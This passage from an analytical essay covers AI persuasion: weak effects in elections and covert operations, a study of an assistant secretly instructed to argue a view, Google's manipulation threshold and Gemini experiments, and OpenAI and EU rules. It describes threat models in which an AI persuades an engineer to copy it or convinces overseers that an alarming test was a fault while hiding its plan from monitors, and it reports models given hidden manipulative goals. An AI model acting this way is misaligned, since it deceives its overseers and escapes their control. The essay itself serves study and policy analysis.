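The direction of the error is evidence against a large late swing caused by those advertisements. It can't show much more, because October polls would already have reflected any persuasion by advertisements in September, and because the error seems to have had another cause. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, finds that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average and attributes most of this to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. In Morris's own September and October polls, people who said they would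 definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14.

Ordinary advertising could also confound the comparison. The polls underestimated the Democratic Senate candidates by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in North Carolina, where the Wesleyan Media Project found that 93% and 84% of late spending, respectively, was pro-Democratic. Advertising doesn't fully explain the polling errors, since the error was about as large in Texas, where two thirds of the spending was pro-Republican.

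The effects that the reach calculation predicts would be too small to detect anyway. In an election with 100 million voters, 57,000 extra votes are less than 0.1% of the total, while polls since 1998 have typically missed by about 2.8 points.

### Covert foreign campaigns

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than most campaigns, but they have not had much success with chatbots either. Tadepalli describes OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far operations spread, meaning none gained a real audience. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

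OpenAI began publishing such reports in 2024, so the first one is weak evidence about what newer models can do. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and an operator with a good model of its own would not appear in the reports.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but a company might be able to insert claims in ways that are harder to notice.

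Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters. They built their own assistant, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid people to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks of normal use, they assigned people at random to one of three groups:

1. Some used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
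2. Some used the ordinary assistant throughout.
3. The rest used the ordinary assistant and then, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion moved answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The interval for the hidden persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so judging by that question alone, it may have had no effect.

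One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never saw it mentioned. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, typically in 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

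The estimated effect on people who received the hidden arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. Hidden instructions seem to have much more effect when the assistant argues for something throughout a conversation than when it makes a passing remark. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that had secret instructions to present it favorably. These conversations moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later.

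The comparison of 1 point with 21 also favors the open conversation because people answered the questions immediately after it, while the effect of a hidden argument might have had weeks to fade. In the experiments with champion debaters, about 14% of the chatbots' effect remained after several months. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded as much, it would fall to about 0.05, not far above the hidden arguments' effect of 0.034. With the slower fading that Chen and colleagues measured over five weeks, it would fall only to about 0.20. The estimated effect of receiving the hidden arguments was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the day before the survey. This also suggests that timing matters, but Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal.

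People given the secretly instructed assistant also noticed its bias slightly. They rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but their use did not measurably fall. A company could have a larger effect by having the assistant raise the subject more often, but the company would then be easier to catch.

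Companies might persuade people more or less effectively than this experiment did. The researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added features to steer them toward economics, all of which should have helped the hidden persuasion. On the other hand, they only gave the models written instructions and didn't train them to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study.

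### Attachment

People might be more open to influence from a chatbot they feel close to. In a four-week study, the UK AI Security Institute examined how attachment to chatbots develops. Gausen reports that people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and compares this pattern to addiction. Chatbots that made a moderate effort to build a relationship produced the strongest attachment, perhaps because very eager ones are off-putting.

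Gausen suggests that training models to please people in the short term may favor the features that create this attachment. If so, companies could produce it without meaning to, as OpenAI did with flattery in GPT-4o.

Attachment would mainly increase the share of people who engage with a chatbot, and political campaigns failed to get people to engage. Someone who returns to a chatbot every evening doesn't need a text message or a $1 payment to start talking. But people may want a chatbot's company without adopting its opinions, and Gausen's findings concern companionship, not changes of political view. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people who already trusted the assistant shifted their views more than others, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

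### How to read the missing effects

Tadepalli thinks the experiments test persuasion in "easy mode" because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention. Linch rates current AI persuaders fairly low, mostly because of the same missing effects.

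One could reply that it is still early. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the midterms might be the first American elections in which many voters used AI. One voter in Los Angeles, torn over the mayoral race, asked Claude, which recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. Such voters start the conversation themselves, so no campaign has to pay for their attention, but they are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic from late September 2026 in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

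Another reply is that researchers may be missing some effects. Polls can't detect a shift of a tenth of a point, and researchers can't study covert campaigns that nobody has discovered. Counts of advertisements or texts also miss some uses of AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns testing advertisements on AI models that predict voters' reactions. If this made an advertisement more persuasive, researchers would attribute the effect to the advertisement and overlook AI's contribution.

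These replies make small effects quite plausible. They give less support to the idea that AI is already changing elections on a large scale, since the campaigns, the foreign operators, and Velez and colleagues all tried to persuade people with little success.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which chatbots beat professional canvassers. The campaigns mostly failed to start conversations, while the experiments measured what happens after one has started. But starting conversations is a large part of a canvasser's job, so chatbots have been shown to be superhuman at only the part that comes afterward. Tadepalli treats the missing effects as a sign that AI's test results may not carry over to other "fuzzy" tasks, such as AI research. That seems too strong, because a research assistant already has its employer's attention.

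Narrow systems may shift opinions more than chatbots do. In the experiment on X, switching on the ranked feed moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in about seven weeks, over three times the effect that the secretly instructed assistant had in eight weeks. The two studies covered different issues, so the comparison is rough. The ranker couldn't write or argue, but it had an advantage over the chatbots because people were already looking at what it chose.

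## Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, and the dangers behind it

Chatbots have so far done little to help political campaigns, which have to change thousands of minds. Some of the worst outcomes that people fear from superhuman influence would require persuading far fewer people, perhaps a few generals or one engineer with the right password, so we can learn little about these dangers from elections. But none of them has happened yet, so the case for worrying rests on arguments, each with steps that could be wrong.

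Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, considers persuasion one of the most important AI abilities to worry about. Linch imagines systems substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than former Chinese premier Zhou Enlai. The argument doesn't require their words to be impossible to resist.

### Seizing power and keeping it

A small group might use such a system to carry out a coup. Suppose a coup needs seven of a country's ten generals, and each will join only if at least six others do. If they all expect it to fail, none will join. But if the system separately convinces each general that the others have agreed, they may all join, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed. Linch mentions generals and coups as an example of a self-fulfilling false expectation.

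The plotters would still need to reach every general through a channel the generals trust. One general could ruin the plan by phoning a colleague to check or by warning the government, and the soldiers might refuse their orders anyway. Human plotters have always been able to spread false rumors of support, so the system would have to do it much better than they can.

Keeping power through persuasion may be easier than gaining it. A government that controls the news and the assistants people use every day already has their attention, which campaigns lacked. One worry in the online discussions of 2020 was that large ideological movements would have the most data and money to improve their persuasion tools, and would use them to keep members as well as recruit them. The world might then end up with fewer and stronger ideologies. Velez and colleagues tested a secretly biased assistant and found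 a weak effect, which is some evidence against this, though a government could make its assistant far pushier. Such a government can also imprison its critics, so it's hard to say how much persuasion would add to its power.

### Winning human help

An AI system might also seek help for itself. As Tadepalli points out, a system that can't yet act in the world on its own could convince people to act for it. It might persuade an engineer to copy it to another computer, or persuade its overseers that an alarming test result was a software fault.

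The system has to persuade only one person, but that person must be able to act alone. The system also needs a goal that its developers would oppose, and it has to work out who could help and hide its plan from anyone monitoring its conversations. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine spoke up for LaMDA in public, but the company suspended and then dismissed him, and LaMDA gained nothing. Developers can make it harder for a system to succeed this way by requiring two people to approve any copying of a model.

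The system might not need to deceive anyone. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that was superhumanly good at finding such bargains could be superhumanly persuasive without any manipulation. For example, an overworked administrator might give a program wider access because doing so would save ten hours a week. A series of these bargains could leave the program with more access than anyone would have granted at once. But honest offers are easier for other people to inspect and refuse than deceptive ones.

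### Slower damage to public judgment

Linch also describes harms that don't involve a takeover. Persuasive AI could lead people to believe false things just when they have to make decisions about more powerful AI, or entrench preferences they would have abandoned after more thought.

For this to happen, false beliefs have to spread faster than people correct them. Suppose that each month a persuasion tool convinces a share *p* of nonbelievers to accept a false claim, while a share *c* of believers give it up. In the long run, the share of people who believe it is *p*/(*p* + *c*), which is 10% if *p* is 1% and *c* is 9%. Doubling *p* raises it to 18%, but if *c* doubles too, it stays at 10%. A very persuasive tool therefore does little lasting damage if AI makes corrections equally persuasive.

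Some evidence suggests that corrections have an advantage over falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier conspiracy experiments to 3,996 people and several models. The models could still push belief in both directions, but arguments against a conspiracy theory more often caused large changes. Arguments against it also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for it had little effect. People may therefore pass on corrections more readily than falsehoods they learned from a chatbot. However, the mock posts had no real audience, and someone still has to start the second, corrective conversation.

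Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. If that is right, the first superhuman persuaders may be systems that can also do almost everything else, and persuasion would be a poor early warning.

### What a narrow tool could contribute

A system needs something close to general intelligence to win an engineer's help on its own, because it has to plan, know how its developers work, and respond to whatever the engineer says. A coup requires similar abilities, but the plotters could supply most of them by choosing the targets and writing the messages. A narrow program could then pick the message most likely to work, much as the reward model picked replies for the small Llama.

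Software needs even less capability to help someone keep power or to damage public judgment. A feed ranker could move criticism of a government down the page without understanding the criticism very well, because people would write the posts and officials would decide what counted as criticism. Narrow tools therefore seem most dangerous where someone already controls what a large audience sees.

### The wording of Google's threshold

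Several AI companies have published frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google published its first in May 2024, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in its conversations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on whether the model is more persuasive than humans. A model that persuaded better than any human could fall short of it if severe harm was unlikely to follow, while a mediocre persuader could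 reach it by talking to millions of people.

The framework doesn't define how large a "substantial" change is. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change considerably, because research on severe harm from manipulation has barely begun.

Google describes roughly this process for a model that approaches the threshold:

1. A lower "alert threshold" warns Google that a model may soon reach the real one. Google then assesses how close the model is and prepares a response.
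2. If the model reaches the threshold, Google develops safeguards before releasing it, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and closing abusive accounts.
3. Google writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body decides whether to release the model.
4. Google protects the model's parameters against theft by insiders and by well-resourced groups other than governments. Version 3.1 introduced this stricter level of security.

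Google decided against still stricter security because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

The required safeguards apply only to releases outside the company. Google can keep using and developing a model that has reached the threshold, and it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. This is a weakness if the danger is a small group seizing power, since that group might work at an AI company. Google may also take into account that another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This makes sense for one company, but if all companies reason this way, the least careful one determines how strong everyone's safeguards are.

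The threshold covers only people's misuse of a model. A model that misleads its overseers comes under a separate part of the framework, for assessing whether a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation could let it undermine human control. A model talking an engineer into helping it would presumably count as stealth, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion.

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered economic, physical and psychological harm as well as damage to democracy, and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The manipulation section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is about 15 pages long, twice the length of the cybersecurity section, and includes independent external testing. The chapter on safeguards against misuse covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons but not manipulation. A model over the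 threshold would need such safeguards, so Google presumably judged that Gemini 4 Argon had not reached it either.

### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The method behind Google's tests appears in Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one each on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a policy, on how to divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two food supplements they preferred. They then learned more in one of three ways:

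- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics.
- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro with the same kind of hidden goal but no mention of such tactics, and with instructions not to deceive them.
- The rest read cards with one-sided arguments and didn't use AI.

Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people who started out opposed to the target position switched sides, and whether those who already leaned toward it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They also measured whether participants signed a petition, asked to speak to an adviser, or gave up or risked some of their bonus. The petitions, charities and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned afterward.

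The paper reports odds ratios, but its counts also give the share of people who did each thing:

| | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: gave money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
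| Health: paid for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was most effective in finance. The share of people whose existing leaning grew much stronger was 17% with the cards and 49% with the manipulative version. In health, Gemini had little advantage, and the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. The cards may partly explain the difference between topics, since those in the health studies looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

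The most useful result is that Gemini used manipulative tactics over three times as often when instructed to manipulate people, yet this made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes on policy. Another language model checked Gemini's replies about policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had the instructions and in 8.8% when it didn't. Across all three subjects, results with and without the instructions differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. Two of those were in health, where nobody counted the tactics.

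Some tactics may have backfired. Gemini tended to change fewer minds in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations don't establish cause, since Gemini may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

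Akbulut and colleagues conclude that test results from one country may not hold in another, since outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, those comparisons combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read the cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign or pay regardless of which they had done.

The studies can't show whether Gemini is better than people at manipulation, because no human persuaders took part. They also don't test the threshold itself, because it concerns severe harm, which no ethical experiment could cause. A company can measure how many people change sides about a fictitious fund, but it still has to judge what number would be unacceptable.

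A threshold based on ability is also a poor measure of willingness. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reported that Gemini 3 Pro was willing to argue for extreme positions. Because Google judged the model to be below the threshold, its framework required no special safeguards against this, though Google's ordinary safety rules still applied.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

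OpenAI went in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion and "low" for the other three categories. A new version of the framework removed persuasion from the list on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

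The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last condition poorly if the harm builds up over years, because a company has time to watch for misuse and close accounts. Google also noticed that the harm could be slow, but it kept the threshold and treated the slowness as a reason for lighter security.

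OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for false beliefs that spread slowly than for a coup, which can be quick and hard to reverse. Rules for customers also don't stop a model from persuading its developers before release.

### European rules

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. The ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Distorting behavior can be the system's objective or just its effect, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove that distortion was the objective. Companies could still dispute whether a technique is "purposefully manipulative" if the system learned it on its own.

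The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to Google's framework. Companies that sign it agree to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or important decision-makers. Those decision-makers would include the generals in the coup example, whom a test on ordinary participants might miss. OpenAI signed the code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the EU, though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

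### Pricing programs and feed rankers

Google's framework applies to models with "significant generality", and the European code applies to general-purpose models. Neither therefore covers a feed ranker, however much it influences people, or a pricing program with a table of 3,375 numbers.

The European ban also covers narrow systems, but it may be difficult to apply to them. A program that keeps prices high doesn't manipulate shoppers, who can see what they are paying, so it is a problem for competition law. A ranker might well distort people's decisions, but a regulator would struggle to show that a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in political opinion caused anyone significant harm.

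Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, deals with rankers more directly. It requires the largest platforms to assess whether their recommendation systems endanger elections or public debate, and to offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling. The experiment on X suggests that switching to such a feed may not undo the ranking's influence on users who already follow accounts it led them to.
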